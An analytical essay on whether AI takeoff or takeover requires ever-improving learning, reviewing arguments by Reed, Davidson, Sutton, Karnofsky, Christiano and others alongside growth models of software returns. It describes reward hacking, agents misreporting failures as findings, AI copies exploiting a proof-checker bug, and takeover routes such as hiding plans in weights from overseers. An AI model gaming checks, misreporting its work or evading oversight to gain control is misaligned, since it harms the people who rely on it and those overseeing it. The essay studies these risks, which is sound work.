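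Practice on easier tasks is a less dependable way to get started. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier examples let the model start learning where other methods had failed. Qu and colleagues found that training on easy problems gave early gains on hard ones, but performance then leveled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved, as the model kept refining what it could already do.

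The score also has to be right. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. For example, a model that has to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code in which somebody has already fixed it. Foody adds that a model can't write reliable marking criteria for work at the limit of its own ability. It might get half of them right, and he says training can't work with that much noise.

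### What the practice achieves

Mercor trained an open model on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 worth of computing. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and it also improved on other tests of professional work. Foody sells this kind of data, so he has an incentive to pick a flattering example, but researchers without data to sell have had similar results.

Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University automated most of the process in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026). Their experts described only the general steps of a piece of work. For example, a teacher might explain how to compare pupils' answers with a model answer, group the mistakes and write explanations. AI agents then found suitable real files on the web, picked out facts that a program could check, and wrote tasks and marking criteria around those facts. This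 produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields.

Training a small model on recorded attempts at these tasks raised its score from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, a test of professional work products, and from 5.0 to 21.3 on APEX, which tests longer jobs with office tools. Another model, which had already had a lot of similar training, gained only 3 points on GDPval.

These experiments used the same standard learning method throughout. The models got better at office work because they were given more suitable practice, but they also picked up habits specific to the software they practised in. The researchers compared models trained on recordings from two programs that let an AI operate a computer, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The model trained on Claude Code recordings scored 24.2 when tested in Claude Code, while the other scored 16.1. The OpenClaw model scored higher when both were tested in OpenClaw.

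All this is expensive, though less so than the computing. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and Foody says experts worked 2.5 million hours on Mercor's projects in one quarter of 2026. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry that is dividing the whole economy into ever narrower specialities, such as cross-border company buyouts, and hiring an expert for each.

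### Reed's argument

In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) doubts that companies can reach superintelligence this way. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better and better test scores while its abilities in the outside world lag far behind.

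Reed begins with the fact that models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were nowhere near able to practise law, and still lost at tic-tac-toe. This unevenness makes sense if models get good at whatever they have a chance to practise, but would be very strange if AI progress came from a single general ability. Reed also cites an account by Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one observed failure. This part of his case looks dated, because the Tencent and Fudan method can produce many environments from one expert's description. But that doesn't show that the skills models learn in them extend much beyond office work.

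Reed then argues that for most tasks, nobody has the data AI would need to learn them. The internet is full of computer code, which is a direct record of programmers' work, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most kinds of work still lack a comparable source of data. He is fairly confident, for example, that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

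This is why he objects that greater sample efficiency would not help. He is right that no learner can learn from no data, but how much relevant data a task has usually depends partly on the learner. A new manager has never managed anyone, but she has watched other managers, argued with her siblings and read a few books, and she uses all of it. A worse learner would get nothing from the same experience. Better learning would therefore make more of the existing data useful, though it would not supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a new drone performs against this month's jamming.

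#### Why simulation might not fill the gap

Reed expects AI companies to try simulating the missing practice, but thinks this would fail for two reasons. The first is that the AI systems couldn't tell whether they were improving. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. If automatic grading is that unreliable for programming, success in a simulated election campaign would be a very poor guide to success in a real one.

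*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor at the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a well-known medical case of the same problem. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Reed's other reason comes from economics, and he calls it more speculative. Friedrich Hayek argued that markets bring together knowledge that no single person has. Nobody knows how many people will pay $30 for a new dish until a restaurant puts it on the menu, and even the diners may not know beforehand whether they would. Reed concludes that such information can't be simulated, however clever the simulator, because it doesn't exist until the market produces it.

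This is persuasive about the success of a particular product, but less so about skill. Good restaurant owners can't predict what diners will pay either, but they try things, notice what sells and change the menu. An AI would surpass them if it learned this faster, even if its first guesses were no better.

Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only by working in them, as businesses adopt it and agree to share their data. An AI company could instead set up its own factories and put cameras on the workers, but that would also be slow and expensive. He considers this good news. It would also give whoever holds the data a lot of bargaining power, which he thinks they should use, as Ukraine already does.

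### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson accepts that after an explosion in AI research, companies would at first have no data on how to do most jobs, and that a network trained for AI research could not simply start doing them. But he expects that by then automated researchers will have found a much more efficient way for AI to learn.

Davidson's argument depends on learning methods transferring much better than the networks they train, as AlphaZero and the human brain suggest. He also cites the transformer, which researchers developed for language but which turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. So if AI systems find a method that learns digital tasks from little data, he expects it to learn other tasks from little data too.

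He adds that AI companies would be in a much better position than evolution, which did not select for skill at physics. A company can measure transfer and select for it. It could develop a method on programming and mathematics, then test it on the video game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. If the method did not transfer, researchers would change it and test again. They could also include a few real-world tasks and build virtual ones that closely resembled real jobs.

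Davidson's scenario requires the ability to learn from *little* data to carry over to new kinds of problems. His example of the transformer gives this limited support, because the design carried over to images and robots but each new network still needed a great deal of data of the new kind. People are a better example, but their ability to learn carried over from a messy physical world to tidy subjects such as mathematics. Davidson's scenario needs a method that works first on tidy problems and then on messy ones, which would be new.

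#### Recording a thousand workers

Even an efficient learner would need some data about each job. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience.

The sum is right if a year means a working year. Four months is a third of a year, so 1,000 people would record about 333 years. At 40 hours a week, each person would work about 690 hours in that time, for a total of about 690,000 hours. That equals the whole careers of about eight people, and more than a quarter of the expert hours that went into Mercor's projects over three months. To cover 1,000 different jobs, companies would need a million volunteers and about 690 million hours of recordings. That would be a huge undertaking, though most of the volunteers would only be doing their normal work with a camera on.

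A person learns most jobs in far less than 300 years, so the recordings would contain plenty of experience for a learner as efficient as a person. But each recording would be only four months long, so they might show thousands of lawyers' meetings and not one big lawsuit from beginning to end. They also wouldn't show what people were thinking, or what would have happened if those people had acted differently.

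Today's methods would get much less from such recordings. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that companies would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt wouldn't work, and that such delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years. Davidson's estimate of the time depends on the better learner arriving first.

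Companies might also refuse to cooperate, because a firm's private data often gives it an advantage and an AI that learned from it could end up working for competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could afford to pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or could train a separate AI that worked only for that firm. Separate AIs would learn more slowly, because none would have the experience of a whole industry. He admits that managers may be slow or distrustful and employees may resist, but expects firms in competitive industries to give in once one rival has adopted AI.

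### Choosing a learner without the world

Reed considered the idea of a better learner in May, four months before Davidson's essay. He objected that automated researchers would have no way to pick the right learner. To find out which of two methods is the better general learner, they would have to try both on a wide range of real problems. Evolution had the whole world to test on, but an isolated data centre doesn't have such a range of problems.

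Davidson's plan to test across very different digital tasks is a good answer to most of this. If a method learns World of Warcraft and tax software equally quickly, it probably isn't relying on some peculiarity of either. But digital tasks are alike in that a program can usually restart them, run thousands of copies and record everything that happens. A learner chosen for doing well under those conditions might depend on them without anyone noticing, and then struggle in a job where each mistake costs money and the result arrives a year later. Researchers could deliberately make their tests slow, costly and irreversible, but they would first have to see that these conditions matter.

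Reed's argument also requires AI companies to be more isolated than they are. Many customers already use their models, and Reed himself notes that the companies use them for their own programming and for some marketing and legal work. A few hundred varied problems may be enough for choosing between learning methods, even if they are far too few for learning every job. Davidson's argument is stronger on this point, though nobody has yet produced and tried the kind of method he describes.

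### A world bigger than any simulation

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, doubts simulation for a more general reason. He and Khurram Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder, explain it in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it. Sutton says this must be true because the world contains many other minds. No system can store a correct picture of everything, so it has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

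*The World Is Bigger!* states the idea mathematically for a learner that is part of the environment it learns about. Such a learner stays limited no matter how large it grows.

Sutton calls the reliance on artificial training data "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that has to navigate by echoes, like a bat. Writing useful practice data for it would take someone who already knew a good deal about flying by echoes, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need such an expert.

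The interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia, objected that the newest self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, and that this has worked very well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators. He assumes the engineers trained a car in simulation, found that it behaved differently on real roads, corrected the simulator and tried again. He would prefer a system that builds its own simulator from experience and corrects it when it turns out to be wrong.

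Self-driving cars are evidence for both sides. Most of their practice can be artificial, as Davidson expects, but the artificial practice became good enough only through many years of repeated contact with real roads. Automated researchers could do the engineers' work much faster, but they could make cars encounter rare events sooner only by putting more cars on the road.

If Sutton and Javed are right, an AI that stopped learning when it left the data centre would always be somewhat out of date. To stay current, it would have to keep learning. Javed wants a system that could learn to do anything from its own experience, which is open-ended learning, but their hypothesis does not imply that the learning method has to keep improving.

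### Tasks without a clear score

Some work is hard to practise even when all the data is available, because nobody can say exactly what counts as success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously, but think most tests of it measure only performance on checkable tasks.

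Their main evidence comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, more for computing, and full web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget for AI models unspent.

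The agents also got feedback by sending their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So in this case the agents had fairly good feedback, but were weak at knowing what to do when it was negative.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with a different company's model, failed in much the same ways. The result describes the models of mid-2026 and may not hold for long. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Fable 5.

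It supports Reed's claim that skill on scored tasks doesn't automatically bring skill on unscored ones, but it doesn't support his remedy, since these agents failed at work that AI companies do in-house every day. They lacked research judgement, which a company can train without going out into the wider economy.

### Data, learning and time

How fast AI could master a field outside computing depends on how many rounds of trial and result it needs, and on how long each round takes. If it needs $n$ rounds, one after another, and each takes a time $t$, mastering the field takes about

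$$T = n \times t$$

Suppose a new kind of factory needs 20 rounds of changes, and each round takes three months to show its effect, for a total of five years. A learner that got four times as much from each round would need five rounds, or 15 months. One that learned everything it needed from a single round would take three months, and no further improvement in learning could shorten that. Collecting more data would save time only where rounds can run in parallel.

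For much office work, both numbers are already small. Bookkeeping, contract review and routine programming involve many similar cases, and somebody can usually check the result within hours. The experiments with professional tasks suggest that current learning methods need little more than enough good practice to learn such work. Providing that practice for thousands of jobs would be expensive, but companies are already paying for it.

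Better learning matters most where examples are few or go out of date. Some jobs belong to a single person, and Davidson expects an AI to learn those by following that person around like an apprentice. A negotiator faces an opponent who adapts, and lessons from one war may not apply to the next. Learners can make few mistakes while practicing surgery or driving. People learn all of these skills, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could reach human level, and its copies could then share what they had learned.

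Other things take time to learn. Transformer gives the example of anti-ageing drugs, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which ones work. Dario Amodei, who expects very rapid progress in biology, agrees that experiments that must be done in sequence will cause delays. Part of the wait for new medicines comes from rules and institutions, and Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing could be faster, for example by moving some of it onto computers. Researchers might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts how long a patient will live, but to be sure it was reliable, they would have to follow patients long enough to see whether the predictions came true.

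## Takeover without further gains in learning

AI systems could take control from people without mastering drug development or factory design, so an obstacle to a general takeoff may not prevent takeover. A fast takeoff could also happen without a takeover. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover as one of several dangers that such an explosion would bring, along with takeover by the people who control the most advanced systems.

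### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity even if none of them were more intelligent than a person. He leaves aside whether they would try, but thinks that if they did, and worked together, there could be enough of them to succeed.

His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ calculations per second. With the computation that went into training, the developer could run one copy for

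$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

or 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is rough. If running a copy cost ten times as much, as in Cotra's central estimate, there would be 30 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that using her central figures throughout would give more than 300 million.

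The number of copies is so large partly because the AI learns inefficiently. Training an inefficient learner takes an enormous stock of chips, and those chips can then run the copies. If a better method cut the training computation to $10^{27}$, the same calculation would give only 300,000 copies for a year. The developer could buy more chips, but human-level AI would have arrived before anyone needed so many to train it.

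The population could then grow even if the systems still needed as many examples to learn. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money for more hardware and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the growth of computing power, adjusted for efficiency gains, at about tenfold a year. In a thought experiment that i-SCOOP takes from the report, 1,000 human-level systems growing at that rate become 100 million in five years. The introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky mentions tens or hundreds of billions of such systems, enough to do most of the world's thinking.

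Karnofsky's copies, however, are good learners by the standards of today's AI. He assumes that each can do almost anything a person could do from a computer, which includes picking up an unfamiliar job. So his argument, if it works, shows that AI needn't learn better than people do to take over, but not that 300 million copies of a system with today's weaknesses would be enough. Those copies would have to have learned almost every skill they needed in training and rely on notes for the rest.

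A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could dominate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In its reconstruction, LeCun reasons that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and he expects people's own AI assistants to block persuasion by hostile AI, much as email programs filter spam. Karnofsky had already answered the general objection by arguing that a balance between the owners of AI is no protection if the AI systems side with one another against their owners. LeCun's proposed AI assistants would protect people only if they stayed loyal, so this disagreement has little to do with how well AI learns.

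### Losing control through ordinary use

AI systems might also end up in control because people gave them more and more to do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, so it is easier to train a system to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Christiano expects that systems that try huge numbers of strategies will outcompete human reasoning, and that companies, police forces and legislatures will therefore produce better and better figures by increasingly deceptive means. People might really grow richer for a while, and there might never be a point when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

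Christiano also describes a more violent outcome. Training might happen to produce systems that seek influence, and they would score well because doing what developers reward is a good way to gain influence. They would stay useful and harmless until AI ran so much of society that people could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a natural disaster might then set off such a failure. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that the wording led readers to imagine a catastrophe without armies. He wrote that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so people would face a military force they couldn't defeat.

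Christiano considers a fast takeoff an important risk factor, but the scenario doesn't need one. He is scared even if the change takes several years. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People could no longer reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them.

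The systems in these accounts keep getting better by trial and error. AI companies can improve systems this way with present methods, by collecting results from customers, retraining the model and releasing it again. If Reed is right that AI can become superhuman in most fields only by working in them, this route to takeover is more likely, because AI will have jobs throughout the economy by the time it is dangerous, as Christiano describes.

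*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any scheming by AI. Its premise is that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and people lose much of their power as customers, strikers and taxpayers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't, and the winners can spend their wealth making politics and culture friendlier to AI. People might stay comfortable while their influence disappeared, or they might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

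*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents together. The loss of control amounts to AI takeover only if AI systems, rather than their owners, end up making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise it closely.

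Their scenario needs AI that outcompetes people at almost every job, which is a demanding requirement. But copying makes inefficient learning affordable. If training a system for one occupation costs $100 million and its copies replace 100,000 workers, the training costs $1,000 per worker. For an occupation with only 50 workers, it costs $2 million per worker, so better learning would matter most for rare jobs. Some of the rarest jobs, such as head of government, carry the most power. But a president who relied on AI to provide information and advice and carry out orders could lose much of that power while still in office.

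Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. This is convincing for a single company, but less so for a large country or an alliance, which can change the rules companies compete under. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

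These objections are strongest against a slow loss of control, because people would have years to react. Better learning could therefore make takeover more likely by speeding it up, even if takeover is possible without better learning.

### A large lead in ability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The danger they describe comes mainly from how far the AI surpasses people. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) outlines the reasoning behind such scenarios. AI systems become more powerful, at first through people's work and eventually through their own. At some point they develop lasting goals incompatible with human survival and become able to act on them. The AI's ability to run as many copies also contributes to the danger. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a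 whole civilization*, the book's online supplement points out that software can spread to as many computers as are available, so one superintelligence could quickly become something like a civilisation.

The book also includes a fictional takeover story in which the AI has long-term memory. One critic complains that the story stipulates this ability without explaining what the memory consists of, how it works or how anyone developed it. The complaint is fair if the story is a forecast, because lasting memory is one of the main things present models lack. It has less force against the book's central claim, which is about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. Developing a working long-term memory would also be a single advance in learning rather than open-ended improvement.

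In the branch of *AI 2027* that ends in takeover, learning has already become superhuman. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the developers'. The successor wins the trust of officials and managers, takes over more and more of the work of government and industry, and turns on people around 2030, when it no longer needs them. As in Christiano's account, the AI gets its position by being useful, but its superhuman abilities let it do in a few years what might otherwise take decades.

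*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Byrnes, describes a more sudden scenario, in which a brain-like AI needs very little further research to become superintelligent. Such an AI could gain a decisive advantage before anyone had put it to use, and without redesigning itself. Byrnes also describes how its motives might change, which could lead it to turn against people.

These scenarios don't require learning to improve without limit, because a lead only has to be large enough to win. The argument that comes closest to requiring it is from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, nobody can guarantee permanent control of AI, partly because the systems will keep learning and improving, and will eventually modify themselves. But a system that kept learning by one fixed method would also change enough to make old safety tests unreliable, so this part of the argument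 doesn't depend on the learning method itself improving.

### Whether narrow skill could be enough

A chess program can be superhuman without threatening anyone. The skills that matter for takeover are those that bring power when a system excels at them, such as persuasion, strategy and scientific research. An AI might surpass everyone at several of these and still be worse than people at other tasks, such as driving. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large enough scale or connect them to important decisions. But they also list autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak safeguards among the conditions for a catastrophe, and warn that exceptional performance on one task is not evidence of a complete path to one.

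Ruling people takes fewer abilities than doing all their work. Dictators have seized countries without knowing how to farm or repair a power station, because other people went on doing those things. An AI could depend on people in the same way, which makes it more plausible that it could take control with narrow skills, as long as those skills keep working. People who discover a deception become harder to deceive, so an AI with excellent but fixed skills would have to take control before people adapted.

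### Contact with real opponents

Reed doubts that an AI improved in isolation would get that far. One of his examples is that Claude, Anthropic's model, can write persuasively about strategy for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He attributes this to training that rewarded advice that looks good instead of plans that win.

His other example is his own experience of Twilight Imperium, a board game about rival space empires. A game takes about twelve hours, so Reed rarely plays and has weeks to prepare. He reads strategy threads and plans his turns for every round, but about five minutes into the game his plans are almost useless for predicting what will happen. He expects a self-improved AI that escaped from its data centre to feel as he does by the second round, when his fleets have been destroyed and his intended allies are occupying his home system.

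This is a good argument against a takeover that relies on a detailed plan made in advance. But someone wins each game of Twilight Imperium even though every player's plans fail. An AI would similarly need to adapt better than its opponents, which is a lower standard than predicting what they will do.

It might manage this by learning after its release. Reed raises this possibility but doubts that isolated researchers could pick out a good enough learner. Davidson largely answers that objection with a plan for varied digital tests. Reed also sets too high a standard when he imagines an AI that becomes "rapidly godlike" on leaving the data centre. Human-level learning combined with much faster thinking would already be an advantage against human opponents.

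If the AI learned less efficiently than people, it could try to compensate by running many copies of itself. A thousand copies could each play Twilight Imperium against different people on the same day and pool what they learned. A person who played once a month would need 83 years to play as many games. But if the copies learned as slowly as AlphaZero, which played 44 million games of chess, a million of them would have to play around the clock for 22 days, and at least two million people would have to play against them without sleeping.

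AIs also couldn't replay a takeover like a game, because people would change their defences after a failed attempt and might switch the systems off. Copies could practise many of the parts in ordinary work, such as negotiating or managing a project, but not the whole. So Reed's objection is strong against an AI with no experience outside the data centre, but much weaker against one that has spent years dealing with real customers, colleagues and competitors.

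Keeping control might demand more learning than gaining it. One reader of Reed's essay suggested that an AI that had killed everyone would face a situation so new that its training would be useless. Other critics doubt that AI systems could keep modern industry running after a violent takeover, because it depends on fragile supply chains. A system that learned poorly would do better to leave people alive and working, but it might not realise this, and its takeover could kill them even if the system later collapsed.

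### What copies can replace

Copies replace learning most directly by keeping whatever the original system had in its weights and memory. *From AGI to ASI* adds that systems of the same design can combine the weight changes from their separate training. Learning from recordings of other systems' experience is less reliable, because learning to make good decisions sometimes requires acting and seeing the result.

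Greater speed and numbers also let AI systems do more with what they already know. The DeepMind researchers think that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than today, it would be hard to deny that together they were superintelligent. Such a group could examine every contract or every line of a program at once, whereas a government or company has to choose which ones to check.

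Extra copies help much less when they all make the same mistake. Suppose $N$ copies estimate the same thing, such as how a rival will react to an offer. Each copy's estimate is typically wrong by $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0, and 10,000 copies cut the error to 1% of its original size. If $\rho$ is 0.5, no number of copies can cut it below about 71%. Copies with identical weights probably share many errors. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most of the efficiency gains in today's AI groups to working in parallel rather than to specialisation, and calls it an open question how far a group of identical models can become more than the sum of its parts.

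If a model could not form new concepts, its copies would also be unable to. The DeepMind researchers imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. Running more copies of it would not add to its knowledge of physics. This limitation might prevent a scientific takeoff, but it is a weaker barrier to takeover, because people have often seized power over others without new science.

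Coordination is harder to take for granted. Copies can communicate quickly and might have the same goals, so Karnofsky can plausibly treat them as one side in a conflict. But *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents didn't act as one side. The agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference, and one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. This forbidden trick spread quickly without anyone telling the agents to spread it, but some agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

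Frozen weights also make it harder for any group of AI systems to keep a secret. A system with frozen weights has to use notes or messages to carry its plans from one session to the next, and people may be able to read them. Continual learning would let it store those plans in its weights, where they are much harder to find.

Measured against the three meanings of open-ended improvement, the scenarios make these demands:

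| Scenario | Open-ended learning by an unchanging method | Learning that reaches about human efficiency and levels off | Improvement in learning with no evident ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: human-level copies win by number | Only as much as a person does in a new job | Enough | Not needed |
| Christiano: automation escapes human control | Needed, but companies can supply it by retraining | Helpful, not needed | Not needed |
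| Kulveit and colleagues: people lose influence as AI replaces them | Needed, but companies can supply it job by job | Helpful for rare jobs | Not needed |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: a superintelligence wins | Probably needed; the story stipulates lasting memory | Probably needed | Not needed if a finite lead is enough |
| *AI 2027*, takeover branch | Present | Surpassed before the takeover | Several rounds of improvement, not an endless series |
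| Byrnes: a new kind of AI pulls far ahead | Needed | Needed; people invent the method once | Not needed |

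## How long improvement must last for a takeoff to be fast

A fast takeoff needs a certain amount of improvement within a few years, whether or not improvement continues afterwards. Simple growth models can give a rough estimate of how much. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduce the idea with a toy example in Forethought's 2025 report on automating AI research.

A hypothetical data centre has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in its first two papers halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next halving is harder because the easiest ideas have already been found. If it takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the halving after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of researchers keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer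 than the one before.

Now suppose the second halving takes only three papers, so the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If every later halving also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each will take three quarters as long as the last. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but progress speeds up because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each halving takes.

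### The arithmetic of a thousandfold improvement

Let $A$ stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let $R$ be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The model assumes that

$$A = cR^{\,r}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $r$ measures the returns to software research. Each time cumulative effort doubles, software doubles $r$ times. So one doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, and each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last.

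Once AI does all the research, better software means more researchers on the same chips, so the effort put in each month is proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kA$$

Each doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, and twice as large a workforce does it. Dividing one by the other gives the time a doubling takes as a multiple of the previous one:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

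Each doubling is quicker than the last if $r$ is above 1 and slower if $r$ is below 1. The totals below assume that the first doubling takes three months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30 months | 160 months | about 270 years |
| 1 | 1 | 15 months | 30 months | 60 months |
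| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 months | 10 months | 10 months |

At $r = 1.2$, software becomes infinitely good after about 27 months under the formula. But the thousandfold improvement arrives in month 19, even if research produces no further gains after that. At $r = 1$, progress doesn't accelerate, so there is no intelligence explosion, but software still improves a thousandfold in two and a half years.

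A quick start can also make up for weak returns. Eth and Davidson guess that software might be doubling every month or two soon after full automation, because a company could then have the equivalent of millions of first-rate researchers. With $r$ at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing down. They think that might be close to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, including gains from more and better chips.

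Whether a thousandfold improvement is enough for a takeoff is harder to judge. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that in recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, has brought one jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ten doublings would thus take AI one such jump beyond the level of human AI researchers. That would be a big change, but the resulting system might not be far superhuman. Two jumps would be a safer threshold for a takeoff. They require twenty doublings, and the time needed depends far more on $r$ than it does for ten. Twenty doublings would take about two years if $r$ is 1.2, five years if it is 1, and centuries if it is 0.7.

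The model assumes that a thousand researchers are a thousand times as productive as one, though they would get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. It also keeps $r$ constant and leaves out experiments, the time it takes to train a new AI model, and the data shortages that Davidson discusses elsewhere. AI workers in the model become cheaper but not more intelligent, so Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls what such models describe a "labour explosion". Ord regards these models as something like a lower bound, because AI systems would presumably work on becoming more intelligent as well as cheaper.

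### What is known about r

Researchers can estimate $r$ now, while people still do much AI research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. On very large problems, the median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year, which makes $r$ about 4. They advise treating that figure with particular caution.

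Their better evidence comes from the research behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which used more careful statistics. For computer vision, Epoch counted the people who had published on both vision and deep learning, and compared their growing number with the falling amount of computation needed to train a program to a given standard. The central estimate of $r$ was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were:

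- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints
- 1.6 for the amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard kind

For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary analysis from Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high as for vision.

The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, but the model depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson think the two fall at similar rates, because OpenAI found that both had halved about every 15 or 16 months for image recognition. They also think that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, might double $r$, because they multiply the gains from better training. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again,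 bringing their estimate of $r$ to between 1 and 4. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60% if nobody acts to prevent one. Davidson and Houlden later estimated $r$ at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite that estimate.

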